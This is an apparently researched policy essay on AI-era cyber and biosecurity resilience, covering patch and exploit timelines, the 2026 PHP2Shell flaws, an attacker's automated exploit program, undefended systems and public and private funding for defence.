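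Abbasi blames the amount of work. Organisations closed more cases than in any earlier year, but the total number of cases grew by 78%, from about 296 million to 527 million. Verizon's analysts suggest that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that applies as long as people have to assess each flaw, approve the change and wait for a maintenance slot. Qualys has a commercial interest in concluding that only automation can help. But if the analysts are right, the projects that use AI to find thousands of new flaws will add to a backlog that was already growing.

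### Why exploit times disagree

Published figures for how quickly attackers exploit flaws seem to contradict one another. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out. Its earlier figures were 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

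Part of the difference comes from when each company starts counting. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, and VulnCheck from the day a flaw appears in the public CVE catalogue. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that an attack sometimes follows a public warning but comes before the catalogue entry. VulnCheck counts such an attack as early even though defenders already knew about the flaw. The security company Rapid7 (2026) uses a different end point, the day CISA adds the flaw to its list.

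A few flaws that spies used secretly for months can also make the mean time from patch to first attack negative, even if most attacks follow the patch. For example, if attackers first exploited five flaws 60 and 20 days before the patch and 5, 10 and 30 days after it, the mean would be −7 days and the median +5. Old flaws, by contrast, raise VulnCheck's median, since 11% of the flaws in its 2026 sample had been public for more than four years before anyone saw an attack.

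VulnCheck reports that 29% of the exploited flaws in its 2025 sample were first attacked on or before publication, compared with 23% in the first half of 2026. The share first attacked in the following month rose from 9% to 15%, so the total attacked within a month of publication stayed at about 38%.

Google's later figures look worse. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, which are flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. That total was within the range of the previous four years and averages about eight a month. Google counted 22 in August 2026 alone. One month could be a fluke, but VulnCheck's data end before then.

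Attacks move much faster once intruders are inside a network. CrowdStrike found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to a second. Intruders in Mandiant's investigations went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, according to SecurityWeek. That is down from 146 days in 2015 but up from 11 in 2024. The two companies studied different intrusions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a defender who takes days to notice an intruder will usually have more than one machine to clean.

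### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, defenders raced to patch PHP2Shell, the pair of PHP flaws that Hacktron used to compare frontier and open models, while attackers tried to exploit them. The flaws affected every PHP version from the previous decade. Most of the dates in this timeline come from Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Times are in UTC.

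| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 24 August | The security companies Calif and Wiz separately report the problem to PHP's developers |
| 17 October | An unknown attacker tries to exploit the flaws on a decoy server that belongs to Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin to circulate, and PHP brings its release forward by a day |
| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Further attempts, apparently by several attackers, reach Amazon's decoys |
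| 21 October, later that day | PHP releases the patches. Cloudflare sees tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours |
| 26 October | CISA adds the flaws to its list of exploited flaws |

PHP's developers had 71 days between the first report and the patch, and the flaws stayed secret for most of that time. Amazon doesn't know how the first attacker learned of them, and nobody has shown that a real website was compromised before the patch. But the attempt on 17 October came before the announcement, so defenders can't assume they have until a flaw is announced to protect their systems.

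Without a patch, the remaining option was to take systems offline. French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took down websites. The European Union's emergency response team advised organisations that couldn't update immediately to isolate their applications from public networks, according to Infobae's *Amazon detectó intentos de explotación de PHP2Shell* (2026). Japan recommended shutting down websites as a last resort.

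Installation was unusually fast once the patch existed. Hacktron cites data from Wiz showing that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in a week. If installation followed the exponential curve, it took about six days on average, roughly four times as fast as in the Qualys data. The publicity and the ease of updating a web server probably helped.

Many other products contain PHP, and their owners had to wait for the manufacturer to fix them. On 28 October the Dutch centre was tracking 757 such products. It listed 144 as fixed, 218 as vulnerable and 354 as under investigation. Attempts to update can also fail. In the same month Alpine Linux, a project that makes an operating system, tried twice to protect the GitLab server that holds its code. The first time, it installed the wrong version. The second update left the flaw open because GitLab had included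 the fix only in its official packages, and Alpine used a different build.

Despite millions of attempts, confirmed break-ins were rare. The security company Sophos withdrew its report of a successful one after investigating further. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security said in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* that one reason was probably address space layout randomization, a standard protection that moves a program's code to a different place in memory each time it runs. But ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* reports that VulnCheck built an exploit that worked on several PHP versions despite this protection. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln warned in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that compromises are usually discovered weeks or months later.

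The attackers therefore also had a slow step, adapting the exploit to each target. A flaw that was easier to exploit could have done much more damage on the same timeline.

### Turning patches into attacks

In November, Google described an operation that had automated turning patches into exploits for some flaws. Its researchers found an unprotected server running a program called exploit_agent, which used several AI models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the program compared popular web applications before and after a patch to find the flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process with no human involved. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and a note in the files called the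 project a pilot.

The server also held stolen data, but Google did not establish that the program had obtained it with one of its own exploits. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not name any victims or say how many there were. The report is good evidence that somebody built and ran such a system, but much weaker evidence of how well it works.

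Because exploit_agent starts from a patch, it mainly threatens organisations that install patches late, which is most of them by the measurements above. Attackers with less complete automation are already fast. In August 2026 an attacker who probably used AI tools hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers, four days after the flaws were disclosed, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. Attacks this fast don't always need AI. Amazon's CJ Moses reports that groups linked to China were trying to exploit another web flaw within hours of its disclosure in December 2025.

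Automated attacks also have weaknesses. Google says that current attack programs "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Much of the attack code that AI produces doesn't work, and hundreds of useless exploits for PHP2Shell appeared online after the patch. Defenders still have to spend time testing each one to find out whether it is dangerous.

### Faster patches and the damage they can do

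Google says defending at human speed is no longer feasible and offers a service that finds and patches flaws automatically, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*. Governments have also shortened their deadlines for fixing flaws. Veracode (2026) reports that by August CISA was giving 72 hours to fix some exploited flaws, instead of the usual 30 days.

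A company that controls every copy of its product can meet such deadlines. When a researcher reported on 17 October that eight of the keys used to certify websites' identities were unsafe, Google blocked them in its Chrome browser within two hours. GitLab patched the copies it runs for customers before it disclosed a serious flaw on 21 October, but customers who ran their own copies had to update them afterwards.

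Even large companies sometimes choose to update more slowly. After a flaw in a widely used compression program became public on 21 October, Amazon updated the affected parts of its cloud in phases that it planned to finish nine or ten days later. Phasing limits the harm from a bad update. Suppose a company has to update a million customer machines, and one update in a thousand crashes every machine it reaches. If the company updates them all at once, the bad update crashes a million machines. If it updates 1% first and waits 12 hours, the bad update crashes 10,000. But each of the other 999 updates then leaves 990,000 machines open to attack for 12 more hours, and that delay matters more than it used to when exploits appear on the day a flaw becomes public.

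The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 was an outage of this kind. Hackaday, citing Reuters, says experts and US officials think rushed patches caused several outages at airlines, banks and workplaces in late 2026. Waiting doesn't reveal every fault, though. Microsoft installed a fix in July that caused a worldwide failure of its email and office services in November, when the company moved more traffic onto the affected servers. During the outage, a pool's dosing system at a German hotel added too much chlorine, the warning email never arrived, and four guests went to hospital. Microsoft had tested the fix on smaller machines than the ones that failed, so a more realistic test might have helped more than a longer one.

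AI can speed up writing a patch much more than checking that the patch is safe to install. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review*. These customers get patches sooner, but with less testing by Canonical. Trail of Bits found regressions in one in six accepted patches, which suggests that installing early is reasonable for a website under attack but a bad idea for a hospital's intensive-care equipment, unless the hospital can test the patch itself.

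Researchers who find flaws are also giving defenders less time. Google's Project Zero used to wait up to 90 days for a fix, and then another 30 for users to install it, before publishing the details of a flaw. It is dropping the extra 30 days, and will cut the total to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. It argues that attackers can now use a patch to work out how to exploit the flaw almost immediately, so keeping the details secret after the patch is released protects few people. Software companies will have a stronger reason to fix flaws quickly, but customers who can't install patches quickly will lose some protection from less capable attackers.

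### Defences that don't need to know the flaw

Installing patches faster doesn't help against an attack that comes before a patch exists. A group of suspected Chinese spies exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter, software that companies use to manage many virtual computers, for more than two months before its maker released a fix. Defenders against such attacks depend on measures that are already in place and that work whatever the flaw is.

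The randomization that hindered PHP2Shell attacks is one such measure. Another is a policy that tells a visitor's browser which other sites a web page may load programs from. In November 2026 an attacker added malicious code to a testing tool that websites such as Zoom and the BBC load into their pages. A strict policy would have blocked the attack even if nobody knew about it in advance, because the harmful part came from the attacker's own site. Hackaday reports that 178 organisations were affected, and that only 24 of the sites had a policy that worked, while 68 had none and 50 had one that let the code through.

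Inside an organisation, containment means separating networks and cutting off machines that behave suspiciously. CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes leaves little time for a person to read an alarm, consult a colleague and disconnect a server, especially at night. Software can disconnect it in seconds, but a false alarm then interrupts work. If a program wrongly isolates a server for ten minutes once a month, an online shop will hardly be affected, but a hospital might lose access to patient records during an operation. It makes sense to automate the isolation of office computers first and leave a human in charge of systems whose loss could kill someone, provided that an intruder can't reach those systems from the office computers.

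Memory-safe programming languages go further by ruling out most errors in which a program reads or writes parts of memory that it shouldn't. According to Passwork's summary of Verizon's report, 89% of organisations had to patch such errors in 2025. The PHP2Shell flaws were errors of this type.

Software written in a safe language can still depend on unsafe code. Java is designed to prevent memory errors, but in November 2026 researchers disclosed one in Java itself, in a piece of hand-tuned machine code that speeds up a common operation. Safe languages also do nothing about stolen passwords or badly configured servers. AI may make it much cheaper to rewrite old software, and each rewritten part would then need fewer emergency patches. But organisations would still have to test and install the new version, which are the slowest steps for defenders.

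### Steps that stay slow

Suppose a water utility takes two days to notice a warning and three to decide what to do. The supplier needs ten days to build a patch and one to distribute it, and the utility then waits 60 days for the next planned shutdown, when it can install the patch safely. The whole process takes 76 days. If AI cuts each of the first four steps to an hour, the process still takes just over 60 days, only 21% less.

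AI can do little about the last step. The Five Eyes agencies single out operational systems, which control physical equipment, for their long update cycles. A simulation may reveal some faults in an update early, but engineers still have to see how the real pumps and valves respond, and they can't speed up a month of operation. The utility could shut down sooner, but that would interrupt the water supply to prevent an attack that might not come.

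Some equipment can't be patched, and some connected devices stay in service for 20 years. In November 2026 the manufacturer SonicWall told customers to replace one generation of its firewalls immediately. Someone has to make, deliver and connect each new device, and thousands of customers may order at the same time. The same manufacturing limits apply to masks and vaccines.

An adaptation buffer of a few months is too short for slow work such as replacing old equipment, so organisations have to begin it before they know which attack is coming. In the meantime, a utility can disconnect its old equipment from the internet and make sure that staff can run the pumps by hand, both of which take much less time.

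## What happens when nobody is responsible for defending a system?

A water utility that waits 60 days to install a patch still has someone whose job is to install it, but many systems have no responsible owner. Many people depend on these systems, yet nobody has both the duty and the means to defend them. The people who could repair them may have little reason to, while the people who would suffer from an attack lack the money or the authority. Better AI tools don't help until someone decides to use them.

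### Who pays and who suffers

Suppose a company processes blood tests for several hospitals. For €200,000 a year, it could cut the yearly chance of a crippling cyberattack from 5% to 1%. An attack would cost the company €2 million and the hospitals and their patients €20 million. Better security would save the company an average of €80,000 a year (4% of €2 million), so it has no financial reason to pay €200,000. But the company, hospitals and patients together would save an average of €880,000 a year, more than four times the price of the security.

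Suppose a defence costs C and lowers the chance of an attack by Δp, and an attack would cost the owner L and other people E. The owner gains from the defence only if Δp × L > C, but society gains whenever Δp × (L + E) > C. Economists call E an externality. When E is large, owners will fail to buy many defences that are worth their cost to society.

Another problem with shared defences is that people can benefit from them without paying. Suppose 1,000 companies rely on the same free program, and a single €50,000 repair would protect them all, saving each company €500. The repair is worth ten times its cost, but someone has to pay for it. No company would gain by paying for it alone, and each would rather leave it to the others.

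Some owners do want to defend their systems and simply can't afford to. This is common among small public bodies.

### Four examples

OpenSSL is a free, volunteer-run program that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw called Heartbleed in 2014, the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from contracts.

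Attackers can exploit a shortage of maintainers. One unpaid person did most of the work on XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining trust by helping out, then in early 2024 hid code in a release that would give access to servers. A Microsoft engineer discovered the code by chance while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

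**Devices without support.** In October 2026, attackers disrupted refrigeration at about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* reports that they raised target temperatures to 50°C, which spoiled food, set off sprinklers and started fires. One manager thought the attack began at about 11 p.m., but nobody at his shop knew until a delivery driver found the stockroom flooded at 4 a.m.

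Danfoss, which supplied the refrigeration software, said most of the affected systems were older products that it no longer updated, according to Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets*. It had released fixes for flaws in a current model, but these don't seem to have covered the unsupported version. Danfoss had advised customers to upgrade, but a shop whose fridges still keep food cold has no obvious reason to replace the computer that controls them. Heartbleed also left some devices without a fix. Murphy and Stone note that manufacturers had to rebuild and test products containing OpenSSL, which never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

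Support may not have been the deciding factor in France, because nobody has publicly established how the attackers got in. Poireault (2026) reports in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* that the attack also affected at least two shops with controllers from another brand, Dixell. According to *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* (Developpez.com), more than 1,300 refrigeration dashboards had been open to the public internet for months, and 85% of them ran outdated software with known flaws. Even a fully supported controller is at risk if anyone can reach it online and its owner never installs the updates.

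**Small public bodies.** About nine in ten of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve 10,000 people or fewer. In November 2023, attackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Anyone could reach the device from the internet, and its password was reportedly still the default, 1111. Staff switched to manual operation, and the water stayed safe.

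Earlier that year, the Environmental Protection Agency had told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and two industry associations sued, partly over the cost to small utilities, and the agency withdrew the requirement a month before the attack. A separate federal law requires only water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their cybersecurity risks.

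In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and quickly told the world. Other governments used the warning to prepare, but dozens of them also banned flights from southern Africa within days, which hurt South Africa's tourist industry at the start of its summer season. A government deciding how much to spend on disease surveillance could reasonably conclude that most of the benefit goes abroad and that being first to find a virus is expensive.

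### Paid engineers and volunteers

Anthropic's figures from May 2026 are the closest thing to a comparison between owners who can repair their own code and projects that rely on volunteers. The table shows the repairs that business customers made with Anthropic's Claude Security product alongside those that open-source maintainers made to flaws the company had reported.

| | Business customers' own code | Open-source projects |
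|---|---|---|
| Flaws patched | Over 2,100 | 97 |
| Flaws found or reported | Not published | 1,596 reported |
| Period | Three weeks | Several months, to 22 May 2026 |
| Severity | Not published | About 530 high or critical |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Mainly Claude Mythos Preview |
| What counts as patched | A fix made with the tool | A released fix that Anthropic knows about |

The missing number in the second row is the biggest problem. Without it, nobody can calculate what share of their flaws the businesses fixed. The 2,100 might also include many minor flaws. The businesses chose to use the tool, whereas many maintainers received reports they hadn't asked for. Anthropic, which sells the tool, supplied all the figures.

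Still, paid staff probably explain much of the difference. Firefox is also open-source, and Mozilla's paid engineers fixed hundreds of flaws in a single version, so publishing the code doesn't by itself make repairs slow.

Most volunteers do not ignore the reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* says that maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 of the 1,596 reports (91%) by 22 May. They also seem to have dealt with serious flaws first, having patched 75 of the roughly 530 rated high or critical (14%) and 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out unpatched flaws, so the typical wait is likely to be longer.

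By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of 5,087 reports, or 71%, according to Anthropic's dashboard. Some of the unanswered reports were probably recent, but the drop in the acknowledgment rate also suggests that maintainers were struggling to keep up. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

Volunteers will soon have less time to fix flaws. Hackaday notes that the shorter deadlines Anthropic is introducing in January 2027 also cover less serious flaws, which Anthropic will disclose after 45 days. A company can assign more engineers to meet a shorter deadline, but a volunteer with a day job usually can't, so the deadline may only bring forward the date when attackers learn about the flaw.

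### Organisations that wait to be attacked

Many organisations with paid staff are also slow to defend themselves. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone call them trailing-edge organisations. They think only a few leading companies invest more in defence as the danger grows, though arguments about whether AI favours attackers or defenders usually assume that defenders in general will. Most others raise their spending only after a successful attack, so better defensive tools do little to protect them before then. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the previous year.

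Systems also go undefended at companies that can afford security. The credit-reporting company Equifax had a security executive, IT staff and regular audits. One audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's equipment, but Equifax had not followed this advice when the US government warned it about a serious flaw in March 2017. Staff patched the systems they knew about and missed an old web application. Attackers got in through it in May, and Equifax didn't notice until the end of July. They stole records on about 148 million Americans.

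Most of the people whose records Equifax lost had never chosen to deal with the company, which sells information about borrowers to lenders. Equifax later paid at least $380 million in compensation, or about $2.60 per person.

Murphy and Stone argue that waiting to invest in defence becomes much riskier once AI ends the shortage of skilled attackers. An organisation that invests only after an attack may have to compete with everyone else to hire the same specialists. Replacing old systems can also take years, during which the organisation remains an easy target.

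The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Victims paid the attackers only about $250,000, so the damage was 16,000 times what they collected. An organisation that feels safe because nobody would profit from attacking it is protected only against attackers who want money, not against those who want to cause mass harm.

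Murphy and Stone's evidence is stronger on how weak these organisations are than on a coming surge in attacks. Their detailed cases date from before modern AI, and the exploitation data for the first half of 2026 didn't show a clear surge. The supermarket fridges attacked in France are just the kind of neglected target they had in mind, but no evidence has emerged that the attackers used AI.

AI could help trailing-edge organisations too. Murphy and Stone think a program that continuously looked for forgotten machines would probably have found Equifax's old application. But each company's network is different, so installing such a program takes money and staff. They suggest starting with cheaper steps, such as giving one executive the authority to order repairs and measuring how long patches take.

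### Countries with weaker defences

Attackers can use an open-weight model against targets in any country. Countries with weak cybersecurity and health agencies and no frontier AI developer face the same attackers as other countries, but have fewer people to remove intruders, rebuild computers or recognise a new disease.

In April 2022, the ransomware group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies. Tax and customs systems stayed offline for weeks, and the president declared a national emergency in May. At the end of that month, a second group attacked the public health service, which shut down its computers and went back to paper. The United States later gave $25 million towards recovery and better security. Costa Rica is a stable, middle-income country, and a poorer or less stable one would probably have found it harder to cope.

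Developers could overlook poorly defended countries when they decide whether the world is ready for a model. Suppose that releasing a model would lead to 100 attempted attacks on hospitals in each of two countries, and that 5% would succeed in the developer's own well-defended country and 40% in the other. A developer that considered only its own country would expect five successful attacks, but the total would be 45.

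Neglecting weaker countries also puts rich ones at risk. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people and reached Europe and the United States. A pathogen that spread through the air could travel much further in three months.

A country that runs few services on computers has less for a cyberattack to disrupt. Some protection also crosses borders easily. A software update can reach supported phones everywhere on the same day, and governments can buy security from foreign companies, though they then depend on those companies in a crisis. But nobody can copy a trained health service or a rapid-response team the way they can copy software.

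Releasing capable models can still be justified, since withholding them also keeps them from defenders in the countries that most need help. But strong resilience in a developer's own country doesn't justify careless release. A delay long enough for American banks to prepare may be much too short for hospitals in Costa Rica, and any delay will help those hospitals only if somebody uses the time to strengthen their defences.

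### Which remedies work?

Paid maintenance provides the labour that volunteer projects lack. After Heartbleed, technology companies pledged millions of dollars through the nonprofit Linux Foundation, and OpenSSL was able to support more full-time developers. OpenSSL still has flaws, including a recent one marked critical on Anthropic's dashboard, but the project is now better able to repair them. Anthropic has since partnered with Alpha-Omega, an industry project that will help maintainers sort through bug reports. Patch the Planet, whose specialists write fixes for maintainers to review, has had encouraging early results, but there is no controlled comparison of similar projects with and without paid help. Donors also tend to give late. OpenSSL got its money only after Heartbleed had exposed the donors' own systems.

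Governments can instead make manufacturers bear more of the cost of insecurity. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024. As adopted, it requires manufacturers from 11 September 2026 to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products with secure default settings and fix flaws for a support period that reflects how long the product is expected to be used, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

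It is too early to know whether the Act will make products safer. Its main duties don't apply to products already on the market unless someone substantially modifies them, so most of the old fridge controllers in French shops will remain exempt. The Act also largely exempts people who give software away without making money from it. This is sensible, because an unpaid maintainer threatened with a fine would be more likely to quit than to make repairs faster.

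Murphy and Stone propose letting people sue organisations that lose their data through negligence. If the blood-test company in the example were liable for half of other people's losses, its expected saving from the €200,000 defence would rise from €80,000 to €480,000 a year, making the defence worth buying. But if the company had only €3 million to lose, the saving would be at most €120,000, less than the defence costs. Liability therefore works best on large companies. Murphy and Stone also warn that small organisations may not know they could be sued.

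Secure defaults have the best measured result. In 2021 Google turned on two-step verification for more than 150 million accounts, and it reported that compromises of those accounts fell by half. Google was assessing its own work, but the effect is large, and account holders didn't have to act first. After the Aliquippa attack, the controller's manufacturer changed its software to make customers replace the default password. Such changes can't reach products that no longer receive updates. Shops also can't fix every bad default themselves. Hackaday reports that VulnCheck found 14 flaws in a Dixell refrigeration system, and that the system's software contained a fixed master password for the administrator account.

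Forced retirement would require owners to replace unsupported equipment or disconnect it. In the closest American precedent, Congress created a programme in 2020 to help small telecommunications companies replace equipment that the government distrusted, made by the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The programme provided $1.9 billion, but the approved costs came to almost $5 billion, and Congress didn't cover the difference until December 2024. Without enough money, many rural companies couldn't finish replacing their equipment.

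Disconnecting a device from the public internet is much cheaper than replacing it. A regulator could check compliance by scanning the internet for exposed dashboards, as researchers already do. Advice alone may not be enough. France's cybersecurity agency warned in October against exposing refrigeration controllers to the internet, but similar attacks followed in at least nine European countries in November, according to Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets*.

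### American support for local defenders

Shared services suit small public bodies, which can rarely afford their own specialists. In the United States, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) gave free monitoring and advice to 18,000 organisations, including public hospitals, utilities and schools. Quinlan (2026) reports in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* that the federal government has withdrawn part of MS-ISAC's funding. A separate programme of cybersecurity grants for state and local governments expired in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it a year later.

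In June 2026, associations of state and local governments asked the Senate for $300 million to fund the grants for a year, roughly what the programme had cost before. States must spend at least 80% of the money on local services, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). Splitting that $240 million equally among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments would give each less than $2,700, enough for perhaps a week of a specialist's time. If the governments shared specialists instead, the same money could employ 1,600 of them at $150,000 a year.

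Congress has considered several ways to restore support, including a bill from Senator Mark Warner described in GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). CIS, which operates the centre, has also announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that states may spend their federal grants on membership, but unless Congress renews the grant programme, they can use only money from earlier awards. In November, technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew it, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

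That month the House of Representatives did pass a bill that would have government agencies produce and distribute cybersecurity guidance for small businesses, according to FedScoop's *SBA cybersecurity, manufacturing web portal bills pass the House*. The bill still needed the Senate's approval, and guidance is of limited use to a business that has nobody to follow it.

Local election offices have had similar cuts. NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that their information-sharing centre used to be free but now offers limited services to paying members. Two Democratic lawmakers complained that poorer communities can't afford to join. They also accused the government of withholding $39.6 million that Congress had set aside for election security, and objected to the removal of hundreds of CISA staff.

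State officials have testified that the grants improved coordination and readiness, but their states received the money, and their testimony can't establish how many break-ins the grants prevented. The main arguments for restoring the funding are that sharing specialists saves money and that many local bodies can do little alone.

### A strategy that depends on government

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to nonproliferation, but they admit that governments are bad at providing it. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that resilience requires many decision makers to work together. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, and agencies have to cooperate, build early-warning systems and help local bodies use the warnings. They say decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have left the US government poorly equipped for this.

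Restrictions on AI companies are easier to impose, because the president can sometimes act alone. Kapoor and Narayanan also understand why people find these restrictions morally satisfying, since the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. They still want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, which would also help with future technologies. They warn that if a country relied on nonproliferation and neglected resilience, it would suffer more when the restrictions eventually failed.

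Their admission weakens their case considerably. Much of their criticism of nonproliferation is about what would happen in practice, including leaks and expanding government powers, so resilience should be judged the same way. Congress let a grant programme of about $300 million a year lapse and hadn't restored it a year later. It is hard to believe that it will organise the protection of every hospital and water utility in the few months before attackers can download a dangerous model.

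Poor coordination would also harm nonproliferation, since a lasting ban needs many governments to cooperate. But governments can benefit from resilience even if they do only part of it. One hospital's offline backups are useful even if the next hospital has none, whereas a ban on publishing dangerous models can fail after a single release.

Some resilience measures also require only a few people to agree. Google could change its own default settings, and one European law will cover manufacturers that sell in 27 countries. Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strongest for measures like these and much weaker for rural water systems and disease monitoring in poor countries, which need governments to keep paying for other people's protection.

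## What does resilience cost, and how should effort be divided between it and prevention?

Pandemic plans give the best idea of what protecting a whole country would cost. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on preparedness, including $24.2 billion on vaccines. Earlier that year the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense had asked for about $10 billion a year for a decade. Congress provided far less than either sum.

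Both plans are cheap compared with a pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in October 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting lost output, deaths and lasting ill health. If a pandemic that bad had a 1% chance each year, the expected loss would be $160 billion a year. The White House plan would have cost $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year, so it would pay for itself if it cut the expected loss by 4 to 6%.

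Some individual measures cost much less. Reusable rubber respirators sell for roughly $20 to $40. Buying one at $35 for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.75 billion, plus filters, fitting and storage. In recent years Congress has given the national stockpile about $1 billion a year for everything it holds.

The cost of rewriting old software varies enormously. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and more than A$1 billion replacing the system that ran its accounts. AI may make such work cheaper. In 2025 Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry proposed using it to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into a memory-safe language by 2030, for about $100 million. Nobody has yet shown that this can be done at that price.

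A British research agency, ARIA, is funding teams to test a related idea, that AI can make formal verification practical for essential systems. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, within a £59 million programme. The owners of these systems would still have to pay to test and install whatever the teams produce.

### Pledges and spending

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, made the largest pledge, $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) points out that the pledge has no time frame and that the nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million in 2024.

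Bret Taylor, the Foundation's chair, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. This includes spending on jobs and community programmes, which are not part of the $25 billion pledge. At this pace the Foundation would need at least 25 years to spend the pledge, although it presumably means to speed up. Attackers, meanwhile, may need only months to get a capability after it appears at the frontier.

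Wojciech Zaremba, the programme's head, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that by June the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. This is about 0.5% of the pledge. Only two of the programme's four aims, biosecurity and cybersecurity, concern resilience against misuse. The other two are the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people.

Other causes have received similar amounts. The Foundation's first life-science grants totalled $100 million. It then gave more than $125 million for health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). These may be excellent uses of the money, but they mean that not all of the $25 billion is spending on defence.

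Britain started on a much smaller scale. In May 2024 ministers offered up to £8.5 million for research on making society more resilient to AI, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced the first 20 awards, of up to £200,000 each, so the round cost at most £4 million.

The government announced far more in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promises £100 million of public money for the laboratory, which will also work on detecting outbreaks earlier. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists another £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities in essential services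 and the wider economy. The four sums total £295 million. The government also promised £120 million for the AI Security Institute, whose main job is to test AI models.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion, with no deadline | Curing diseases and AI resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation, June 2026 | Over $130 million | First AI resilience grants |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $1 billion | Security tools, training and support for essential services |
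| AI Security Institute, first round | Up to £4 million | 20 research projects |
| UK government, October 2026 | £295 million | Biosecurity and cyber defence |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | Up to £200 million | Support for the AI Biosecurity Lab |

The British package was only weeks old in November, so little of it can have been spent on equipment or staff yet. Much of the companies' help also isn't cash. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving the laboratory access to their models and credits for using them, and Anthropic is also providing technical support. Scientists can use the credits to help design a vaccine, but building a factory to make it would take cash.

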